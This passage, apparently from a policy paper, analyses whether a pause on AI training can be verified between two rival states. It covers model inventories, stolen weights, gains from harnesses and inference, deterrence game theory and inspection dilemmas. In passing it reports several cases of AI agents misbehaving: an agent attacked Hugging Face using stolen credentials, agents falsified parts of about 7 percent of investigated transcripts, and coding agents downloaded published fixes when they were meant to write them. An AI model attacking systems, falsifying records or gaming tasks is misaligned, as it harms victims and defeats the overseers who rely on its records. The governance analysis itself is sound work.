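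Intelligence is much better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't. A source who describes a model in one laboratory adds to A's list, but if A has no source in the ministry, the lack of reports from there is very weak evidence that the ministry has no models. The recommendation also suggests a belief that Washington is far from knowing enough about Chinese development.

A might also learn of an unknown system by encountering it, but the Hugging Face case suggests that this would tell A little. Hugging Face's investigators could examine the attack directly, and they concluded that an AI agent was behind it. They also came across the name of an OpenAI server. The connection to OpenAI emerged when the two companies compared notes and found that the credentials OpenAI had recovered were the ones Hugging Face knew to be stolen. Companies on good terms can settle such a question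 in a day by sharing evidence like this.

If A found an agent in its own networks and asked B about it, B would have much less reason to help. B might also honestly but wrongly deny responsibility, as OpenAI would have done if someone had asked it about Hugging Face on 17 July. Even an honest denial is therefore weak evidence unless B has first searched its records, and A would have trouble finding out whether it had.

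### Copies that nobody controls

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and six smaller distilled versions, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. From then on, neither DeepSeek nor China could have produced a complete list of the places where R1 was running. Download figures don't show how many copies are in use, because one downloaded file can be copied to many servers and another may never be run. People can also alter the models, rename them and pass them on without having to report it.

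*Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines the timing of five releases but says that they cannot be used to estimate how often or how fast different users acquire a model. So an inventory of published models counts only the users who have declared themselves, which gives a minimum number of users but no maximum.

Hardware requirements limit who can run the largest models. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends a linked group of at least 64 accelerators, or AI chips, which most hobbyists and many small firms can't afford. For a ministry or an intelligence service, that many chips would be a minor expense. In the example, 64 chips would be 0.16 percent of the 40,000 that B declared. The smallest distilled models need much less hardware.

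Stolen weights are harder to inventory because they leave no public trace. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the owner's list remains accurate while a second deployment starts elsewhere. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys, but these measures only make later theft harder.

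Unauthorised access to a model is easier to deal with when the intruder doesn't have the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, through an outside vendor's systems. The report came days after the model's limited release (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). If it was right, Anthropic's list of approved users did not include everyone who was using the model. But the model still ran where Anthropic or its partners could cut the group off, which no developer can do to someone who holds the weights.

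A should assume that any government that wants a published model has it and will keep using it throughout the pause. A can then focus on the models B has not published, where a declaration would give it new information. Some of those models may have been stolen, though, so A can't be sure that only B has them.

### How much the owners' records could settle

An optimist could reply that most use of the strongest models takes place in a few large data centres. The companies that own or rent them keep detailed records to bill customers, ration scarce chips and investigate faults. On this view, the records of a handful of companies would cover nearly all the AI work that could matter, so nobody would need to find every copy of every model.

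The incidents of 2026 give this view a good deal of support, since the developers were unaware of them mostly because they had not read data they had already stored. Anthropic had kept the relevant evaluation runs and, once it started looking, found the six that had gone wrong within a day. OpenAI could later date its agents' first message to one another to the minute. It has since been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified more than 100 organisations.

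A company with a few weeks' notice that was willing to pay for the search could therefore produce a much better declaration than on the first day of a pause. Its government could require it to do so and punish it for leaving things out. The optimistic view of what governments could learn about their own companies seems largely right.

Records are weaker evidence when the company or state that holds them has something to hide, because outsiders may then get only a selection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the outside researchers who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. Even so, OpenAI set the scope, the data missed some of the activity, and the researchers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. State A would have to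 expect less cooperation from B, and possibly falsification by people as well as by agents.

Another weakness in the argument is that the important use need not take place where most use does. Serving millions of customers takes many chips, but a military planning office or a team of hackers may need only one copy of a model and a few dozen chips to run it. If B's ministry keeps 64 chips in its own building, A could get complete and truthful records from all three declared data centres, which hold 99.8 percent of B's chips, and still find no mention of the ministry's system. To find it, A would have to search for chips that B never declared.

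## How much can deployed systems improve while training is stopped?

Suppose A found the ministry's system and tested it on the first day of the pause. Within months the system could be more capable than the test showed, even if B never changed its weights. B's engineers could write a better scaffold, use more computation on each task, run more copies of the model, or connect it to new tools and data. If the pause covered only pre-training, they could also keep training it in smaller ways.

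### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that the nonprofit ARC Prize uses to test AI models. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different scaffolds and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other.

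The lower score came from the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move. The model can still see a record of the game and its own visible replies, which it can use to leave itself notes, but the harness drops the oldest turns once the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces old turns with a summary.

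The two headline scores were also measured at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and the better result cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent.

Astra did not improve between the two tests, since the weights were the same. The difference in scores shows how much of its ability the Standard harness left unused. Some press coverage treated the whole gap between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness.

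A could make a more serious version of this mistake. If A tested B's model in a plain harness in January and B switched to a better harness in March, A would see a jump in performance as large as a new model usually brings, and might accuse B of secret training.

Memory probably explains most of the difference. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave a small OpenAI model tasks that depended on a much earlier fact that the harness had since dropped. The model succeeded 200 times out of 200 when it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times when it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the rules, so a model that loses them can't look them up. Lencevicius also tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised its average score from 9 to 63, and the full Provider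 Adapter raised it to 72. These scores are rough, because each came from one run per game, and two runs of the same setup differed by 40 points.

### Better scaffolds, new tools and more data

Most scaffold changes achieve far less than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On their hardest set of tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. However, one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of a single harness with the same model. They found no significant improvement in the number of software faults it fixed, although later releases used nearly twice as many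 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write.

Large gains seem to come when the old scaffold deprived the model of something it needed. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a model that could see only about 20,000 tokens at a time went from solving 43 of 169 tasks to solving 72 once the scaffold shortened old results to make room. With a wide window, the same change made little difference on two of three benchmarks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that elaborate search procedures still help weaker models, but that stronger ones do as well without them. It suggests that developers now train models to have the skills that scaffolds used to supply. If that is right, B would gain less from rewriting its best model's scaffold than from rewriting an old model's.

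Access to data can matter more than the design of the scaffold. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave coding agents a complete log of their earlier moves that they could search with programs, which added 18 points on ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 into an agent system with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck, and the system completed all 183 levels of the public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 percent for the model, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its system, because the games and reasoning settings also differed.

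Liu and Han had to discard early runs in which the agents could use the web, because in 71 percent of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the published fix instead of writing one. Access to outside information can also make a deployed system more useful without making it cleverer. If B's ministry connected its model to intercepted messages or the plans of a power grid, the model could do work that no test of its general ability would have predicted.

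### More computation per task, and more copies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how models' hacking ability changes when they may use more tokens on each task. It measures ability by the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Another AISI study notes that the person running the model needs no special skill to get such gains.

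The gains from extra computation depend on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger compute budgets helped a good deal in hacking, mathematics and work at a computer terminal, and newer models usually reached higher scores with them. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

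Total compute also grows during a pause. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and B uses all of it to run one frozen model, then after a year B can run

2^(12/6) = 4

times as many copies. The pause also frees the half of a laboratory's compute that Gan assigns to capability research. If B moved that half to inference, it could run about twice as many copies on the first day and more than eight times as many after a year.

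With four times as many copies, B can do four times as many jobs at once, such as probing foreign networks, but each copy still makes the same kinds of mistakes. If one attempt at a task succeeds 20 percent of the time and attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. B gains from this only if it can tell which attempt worked, and it gains nothing on tasks the model always fails.

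B could instead keep the number of copies constant and give each one four times as many tokens per task. In AISI's hacking tests, 20 times the tokens gave about 7 times the task length. If the relationship is smooth in between, 4 times the tokens would give about 2.5 times the length, so a model that could do 2-hour tasks could do 5-hour ones. AISI had earlier estimated that, at the lower token limit, new models double the task length every 4.7 months. On those figures, a year's growth in compute would improve B's frozen model about as much as six months of new models would have, at least in hacking.

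For its most important jobs, B could give the model 20 times the tokens on the first day. A year's growth in compute would only increase the number of jobs that could get that many. A test with a low token limit therefore underestimates what B can already do.

### Why post-training blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks and the grading of those attempts are both inference, and only the weight updates that follow change the model. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports that the attempts took 43.8 percent of its reinforcement learning costs, the grading 12.7 percent and the weight updates 43.5 percent. More than half of the money went on running models, so inspectors may find it hard to tell such training from ordinary use.

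The run cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model went from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that if a pause covered only pre-training, B could still improve its models considerably at low cost.

A small amount of training data can improve a model, even at skills the data doesn't cover. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training a model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model became better at software engineering anyway, apparently because it had learned to keep to its goal and check its results.

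Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or strengthens those from pre-training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the model. In experiments with three small models, some could do every part of a task but never combined them, and reinforcement learning could then fail to help. After a modest amount of training on how to combine the parts, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat pre-training as a firm limit on what a model can later learn.

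*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) lets us compare changes that a full training pause would permit with changes it would forbid. AI agents tried to improve a weak coding system that initially scored 32.9 percent on a software benchmark. An agent that could edit only the harness raised the score to 38.0 percent. An agent that could change anything did not edit the harness, but worked on the training and raised the score to 51.7 percent. Each result comes from a single run on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, editing only the harness produced no improvement.

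Older estimates don't separate improvements that require training from those that don't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that "post-training enhancements" tripled the efficiency of AI models each year. The term covered synthetic training data as well as scaffolds and better prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how much improvement would continue during a pause on all training. The paper also cites an earlier study of such enhancements, nearly all from 2022 and 2023.

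### Deployed models as researchers

During a pause, B's existing models can also do research. NVIDIA's agent system spent seven days improving the programs that carry out attention, a central step in running a language model. It explored more than 500 ideas without anyone prescribing the steps. Its programs were up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's standard library and up to 10.5 percent faster than a leading alternative. Such work lets each chip do more inference and needs no training, but the gains are modest for a week of effort on a single step.

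Models can also write scaffolds for themselves and for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points with a scaffold it had written for itself, and by up to 31 points with scaffolds written by stronger models, with no change to its weights. B could use its best model to improve its weaker ones this way, though the returns would probably shrink, since strong models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds.

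Claims of a much greater acceleration rest largely on developers' reports about themselves, such as polls of Anthropic's staff. METR gave those polls very little weight when it estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed. People may well finish individual tasks much faster while the research as a whole still waits for computing time, experimental results and decisions. *VibeTraining-Bench* also found that the AI agents that generated the most tokens did not get the best results. GPT-6 Astra generated by far the most and came second.

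Even a doubling would not carry over to a pause on all training, because Anthropic achieved it while it could train models. Without training runs, neither people nor AI agents can find out whether a new training method works. They can still write code, collect data and design practice tasks, all of which B could use as soon as the pause ended. Models can also attempt those tasks during the pause, and B could later train on the successful attempts.

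### What a pause would have to cover

Each row of the table adds something to the scope of the row above it.

| The pause covers | What can still improve | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Existing models through post-training, and everything below | The next model arrives later |
| Post-training | Scaffolds, tools, inference, research without training runs | Developers can't retrain a model to correct a fault |
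| Capability research, by people or AI | Scaffolds, tools, inference | Intrusive monitoring; some safety research stops too |
| Growth in inference compute | Scaffolds, tools, more tokens for chosen tasks | New chips stand idle; customers wait and companies lose revenue |
| Scaffolds, tools and data access | Very little | Routine software changes need permission, including security fixes |

Post-training is the first thing to add to the pause's restrictions, because it offers large gains for little money. Developers would reasonably ask for an exception to correct dangerous behaviour. But the office-work experiment shows that it is hard to predict what a small training run will improve, so the exception would have to require testing the model's general capabilities before and after each correction.

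A limit on research would close another gap but would be much harder to enforce. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify such a limit, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says some are not ready for use. Much research on making models safer uses the same methods as research on making them stronger, so a strict ban would also slow the safety work that a pause is meant to allow time for. A freeze on chips for inference is easier to define, because inspectors can count chips. It would stop the fourfold growth in the example, but it would not prevent anyone from giving one task 20 times as many tokens.

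Freezing scaffolds would achieve the least for the burden it imposes. The five coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, far more than inspectors could review, and most changes between good harnesses make little difference. A would do better to leave scaffolds alone and test B's declared models at the start with the best scaffolds available and very large token budgets. Later improvements within the range of those tests would not count as evidence of training. A would still need to allow a margin for scaffolds not yet invented. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that this margin should be wide for long tasks in which a model has to remember what it worked out earlier.

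## Is a pause a sound condition for talks when deployed systems are unknown?

State A hopes that a pause will protect it during negotiations with State B and keep the issue under negotiation from changing. This works only if A can verify that B has stopped, A is not left exposed if the talks fail, and the pause covers the issue the talks are meant to settle. A pause that A requires of B before talks begin currently meets none of these conditions. A short, mutual pause with inspections comes much closer to meeting them.

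### Three tests for three kinds of pause

In a unilateral pause, A stops training at its own laboratories and asks nothing of B. A has no promise from B to verify, although B may doubt A's promise to pause. A risks losing its lead because B keeps training. In Gan's baseline, a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before its rival overtakes it. If the talks fail in the eleventh month, A resumes training with almost no lead, and the pause will have delayed only A's next model.

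In a reciprocal pause, both sides stop on agreed terms, which can include inspection. But in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, though about five years of serious effort should make it possible. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that top American officials doubt that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement. While both sides comply, neither gains on the other, so the remaining risk is that one side breaks the pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement by how much it would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. A head start that the other side discovered within weeks would raise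 that chance very little.

In a demanded pause, A refuses to talk until B stops training. A can check that B has stopped only if inspectors may enter B's data centres, and the two sides would first have to negotiate who the inspectors are, which buildings they may enter and what they may record. Without these negotiations, A has to rely on B's word or on its own spies. If A has stopped training too, it risks losing its lead if B breaks a promise that A can't check.

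A training pause keeps the subject of the talks stable only for some subjects. If A and B want to limit how strong the next generation of models may be, a pause keeps that strength fairly constant while they negotiate. If they want to stop existing agents from breaking into each other's hospitals, a pause does nothing. If they want to compare how strong their systems are now, B's systems can still improve during the pause without training.

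| Kind of pause | Can the other side check it? | Is A exposed if talks fail? | What does it freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | B can try, from outside | Yes, and more so each month | A's next models |
| Reciprocal | Not reliably yet; inspections would help | Only to a breakout that A can't answer in time | Both sides' next models |
| Demanded | No, because the sides have not agreed on inspections | Yes, if A also stops | Whatever B really stops |

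### What agreement reveals about B

A government that wants to show good faith has to do something that a government in bad faith would not. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Two of the mechanisms CSET applies to AI fit a pause well. A government ties its hands when it commits itself in public, because people at home and abroad will notice if it goes back on its word. It also takes on installment costs, which come later, because it gives up some progress with every further month of the pause.

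The best argument for pausing first is that a leader that stops training gives up something B can value. B has heard American officials praise safety while they restricted its supply of chips, so another speech won't persuade it. Scher and Thiergart add that a pause would give both sides more time to solve technical safety problems and help society adapt.

A pause is a weaker signal than it looks. A laboratory that stops training can recover some of the cost by renting its idle chips to customers, and a leader can restart whenever it likes. B might reasonably conclude that A gives up little by pausing. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that signals can be noisy and sometimes confuse their audience. This is a particular problem for a pause because its most visible part, the press release, is also the easiest to produce.

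A worse problem is that B may have more reason to agree to a pause if it is dangerous than if it is harmless, in which case its agreement shouldn't reassure A. Suppose the ministry has an undeclared model that is already stronger than anything A has. A pause would preserve a lead that A doesn't know about, while B kept using the model. If B has no hidden model, the same pause would keep it in second place.

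A defender of the pause can reply that the pause did not create the ministry's model. Without a pause, B would still have that model and would soon have its successor. By pausing, A loses time it could have spent training a match for a system it hasn't heard of, a modest loss over two or three months. B runs some risk of discovery by agreeing if it also has to admit inspectors. I find no fault in this argument for a short reciprocal pause, but A's loss keeps growing in a long one, and a demanded one brings no inspectors.

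### When inspection is itself a threat

Since inspectors could settle many of these doubts, a state that turns them away looks guilty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why an innocent state might do it. In their model, B can arm in secret and A can monitor B. Let τ be the chance that A detects the arming in a given period. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency. τ must be high enough that B would rather comply than cheat.
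- Security. τ must be low enough that A does not learn too much about B's defences. Otherwise A would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum for τ and the second a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can work, even though both sides would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the second requirement would disappear, and B could accept as much inspection as A needed. A deal would then be possible however great the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, as in a reciprocal pause, and their main results still hold.

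Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials largely took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little a refusal may tell A. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is hiding a strong system. A B with something to hide would refuse inspectors 90 percent of the time, and a B with nothing to hide would refuse 80 percent of the time, for fear of spies. After a refusal, A should put the chance at

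(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

so its estimate has barely moved. B's refusal of the pause itself may reveal even less, because a country that is honestly behind has a good reason not to stop there.

A can learn more from B's refusal if it asks for less access. In negotiations with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty relied on narrower access and on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. If B refused an arrangement like that for its commercial data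 centres, it could not easily cite fear of espionage as the reason.

The conflict between transparency and security is worse when the banned item is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods, or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman say that states should find it easier to limit warships than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and distinctive. A big pre-training run falls somewhere in between, since it occupies a large building and much of what inspectors might learn there is commercially rather than militarily sensitive.

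The ministry's system would be hard to verify because it needs only 64 chips and sits in a government building next to the intelligence or military plans it was set up to work on. To find out what the system does, inspectors would have to see some of those plans. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examined. B could therefore let inspectors into its three declared data centres in good faith and still keep them out of the ministry. A would then know more about whether B was training than about what B had deployed.

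### How long A would have to respond

Even good inspectors can miss a breakout for a while, so A needs to know how much time it has. Gan models this in several steps, with A as the leader and B as the follower.

The first step is the catch-up time. B advances partly through its own research, at a speed a, and partly by picking up ideas from A, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If A stops while B carries on, the gap G shrinks by a + δG a month. As B gets closer, it has fewer ideas left to borrow and slows down. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it draws level after

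T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In the baseline, B gets 81 percent of its initial progress from borrowed ideas, which is why it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The full model also lets B's research speed up as compute grows and its models improve. Because chips keep accumulating during a pause, a breakout that begins later succeeds sooner. After a year in which both sides comply, the catch-up time is 8.61 months, although the visible gap between them has not changed at all.

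Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the technology. In an open race, the two would expect to share the 4 equally, so each counts it as 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

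| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5 each | 0.6 for A, 3.2 for B |
| A advances | 3.2 for A, 0.6 for B | 1.0 each |

A and B each do better by advancing, whatever the other does. Without monitoring, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where both advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if neither advanced.

Monitoring can change the outcome. Suppose that while B is cheating, inspectors would produce m findings a month on average. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If A learns of the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and B gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. B prefers to comply when

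2.5 ≥ 3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw))

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

The deterrence bound is the temptation to break out, here 0.383, divided by the response window. With a 12-month window, A needs only 0.0319 findings a month to deter B. That rate gives A a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time, which is enough in this game because B has so much to lose. If B tried anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that wanted to be safe from a breakout as well as deter one would want far more monitoring.

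The two countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27m in the baseline, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race. Neither will therefore accept more than

1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

findings a month, the participation bound. The agreement can work only while 0.383/w is no greater than 0.0556, so the window has to be at least 6.89 months. B's catch-up time starts at 12 months and falls below 6.89 in month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, A could still deter B, but the necessary monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth to either side.

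That date depends heavily on the inputs. If A needs two months to restart training, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

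The result also depends on A's willingness to restart. In the table, A gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting while B advances, so its threat to restart is credible. When Gan replaces the assumed chances of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the paper's own simulations, a race becomes so dangerous that A would rather let B go ahead. B would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the danger of a race falls enough to make the threat credible again, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

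### If B is closer than A thinks

Gan assumes that each side knows how capable the other is. The calculations below apply the paper's formulas to the case where A is wrong about B's capability. They do not appear in the paper.

A would not be starting from nothing. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States has watched China's AI progress closely for several years, probably since 2015. Suppose A puts together what it knows of B's products and chips and concludes that B is six months behind and lives mostly on borrowed ideas. It expects a 12-month window and sets monitoring at 0.0319 findings a month. B is in fact six months behind, but undeclared data centres give it as much compute as A, and it has no need to borrow. Gan calculates that such a rival would catch up in 4.4 months. The chance that A discovers a breakout in time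 is then

1 − e^(−0.0319 × 4.4) = 13 percent

and a breakout is worth

0.87 × 3.2 + 0.13 × 1.0 = 2.9

to B, against 2.5 for compliance. Both figures leave out the cost of monitoring, which B pays either way. B does better to cheat, and A believes it has deterred B.

To deter this B, A would need 0.383/4.4 = 0.087 findings a month. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country about 2.35, but the pause is worth only 1.5, so neither side would accept a rate above 0.056. Even if A discovered its mistake on the first day, it could not repair the agreement by adding inspectors at the baseline cost.

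The third row of the table adds a hidden model. The ministry's system is only three months behind A's best, and B's researchers can build on it.

| What is true of B | Catch-up time | Chance that A finds out in time | Value of a breakout to B | Findings a month needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, mostly borrowing, as A believes | 12 months | 32% | 2.5 | 0.032 |
| Six months behind, with as much compute as A | 4.4 months | 13% | 2.9 | 0.087 |
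| Three months behind, with as much compute as A | 2.6 months | 8% | 3.0 | 0.15 |

While B complies, A may see the same thing in all three cases: no breakout, the same public products and the same declared chips. Cheaper monitoring would help somewhat. At half the baseline cost, the countries would pay for up to 0.111 findings a month. That is enough for the second case, but only for about the first five months of the pause, because B's catch-up time keeps falling. It is not enough for the third case.

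A can also overestimate B's strength. If it does, it will pay for inspections it doesn't need or reject a pause that would have worked.

These numbers show which way a mistake pushes the result, but they are poor evidence of how far. The model comes from a working paper by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and takes responsibility for the content. The paper states that its values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and it takes its 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also leaves out uncertainty about what either side has. A fuller model would let A form and revise beliefs about B's hidden systems, and might let A hedge, for instance by agreeing to a shorter pause. The model also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the loss of security that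 worries Coe and Vaynman, so real governments may refuse monitoring well below 0.056.

The game also assumes that a breakout is a serious loss for A even if B's lead is temporary. In the calibration, if B secretly overtook A, A would still reach the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because it would restart on schedule. The assumption is reasonable if B can use a new model at once, for example to break into A's networks, but less so if all that matters is who reaches the top first.

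### The danger from models already in use

A pause has one advantage that doesn't require much trust in B. If both sides really stop, nobody trains a stronger model with unknown properties. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent. The estimate assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other's programme. With a 24-month mutual pause, the probability is 7 percent under this assumption and 79 percent without it.

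The danger from models already in use falls only as safety research advances, so it matters how the laboratories use their spare chips. The simulated probability of a catastrophe is 29 percent if A pauses alone for 12 months and puts the compute into safety research, and 71 percent if A gives all of its compute to customers.

The remaining danger also depends heavily on how strong the models in use are, which A doesn't know. The paper's capability scale runs from 0, a model that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The following results, which Gan does not report, come from applying the paper's danger formula to two points on that scale. For a model at 0, the danger from use is about 0.24 percent a month when the pause begins. For a model at the halfway point, it is about 5.3 percent a month, even with all the safety knowledge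 a leader would have gathered on the way there. Over a year's pause with the ordinary amount of safety research, the danger adds up to a probability of about 2 percent for the first model and 33 percent for the second.

If A thought the strongest model in the world was at 0 while B's ministry was running one at the halfway point, A would expect the pause to be nearly safe and would be badly wrong. The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on an assumed split between danger from use and from training, but the steep rise in danger with capability is harder to dismiss.

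The ministry's model would be running with or without a pause, but a pause would at least prevent a stronger one, which is a good reason to want it. That is a weaker reason to put a pause ahead of everything else, because the unknown models would be the main source of danger during the pause, and A would have learned nothing about them.

### Whether the condition would prevent the talks

Demanding a pause also carries the risk that B refuses and no talks take place. Evidence from 2026 suggests this is likely. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article, reports that many in China saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold on to a lead. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks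 could become another way to contain the country's technology. President Trump also repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, for fear of losing ground to China.

The United States and China have reached some agreements on AI without a pause. In November 2024 in Peru, months after failed talks in Switzerland, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the spring of 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety while laboratories in both countries continued training. Those talks probably wouldn't have got that far if either side had insisted on a pause first.

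The strongest argument for requiring a pause is that talks without one can do more harm than good. Diplomats may spend a year on procedure while each side trains several new models, and the talks themselves can reduce the pressure to do anything else. The Los Angeles Times reported that the talks agreed in the spring had made slow progress by September. China's leaders may also be less opposed to restraint than their spokesmen. That month the country's spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the newspaper that this reflected the private view of Xi's government.

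This is a good argument for proposing a pause early, but it doesn't require A to make a pause a condition for talks. A can offer to stop at the same time as B, for a fixed period and on the same terms, and keep talking if B declines. This offer is harder to portray as a trap, and A loses nothing if B refuses, as long as A hasn't already stopped on its own.

If A wants something from B before serious talks begin, information about chips and deployed systems would be more useful to it than a promise to stop training. In the worked example, A was wrong about B's compute and the ministry's model, and a pause would have corrected neither mistake. The Korea Times article similarly argues that the talks should aim at mutual visibility, so that each side understands what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Even public disclosure could improve a lot. According to Concordia AI, a research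 group, only five of China's ten leading developers of foundation models published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. B would still object on security grounds to saying much about the ministry. But it could begin with its commercial data centres and models, where it has less to hide, and that would give A a better idea of the length of its response window.

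## What do nuclear moratoria and enrichment suspensions show?

Governments have faced A's problem before, when they tried to stop part of a rival's nuclear programme while negotiating over the rest, usually without knowing exactly what the rival already had. The most useful cases are the pause in nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, North Korea's freeze of 1994, Iran's suspensions of uranium enrichment, and South Africa's disclosures of 1991 to 1993, made after it had given up its bombs.

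### Three years without nuclear tests

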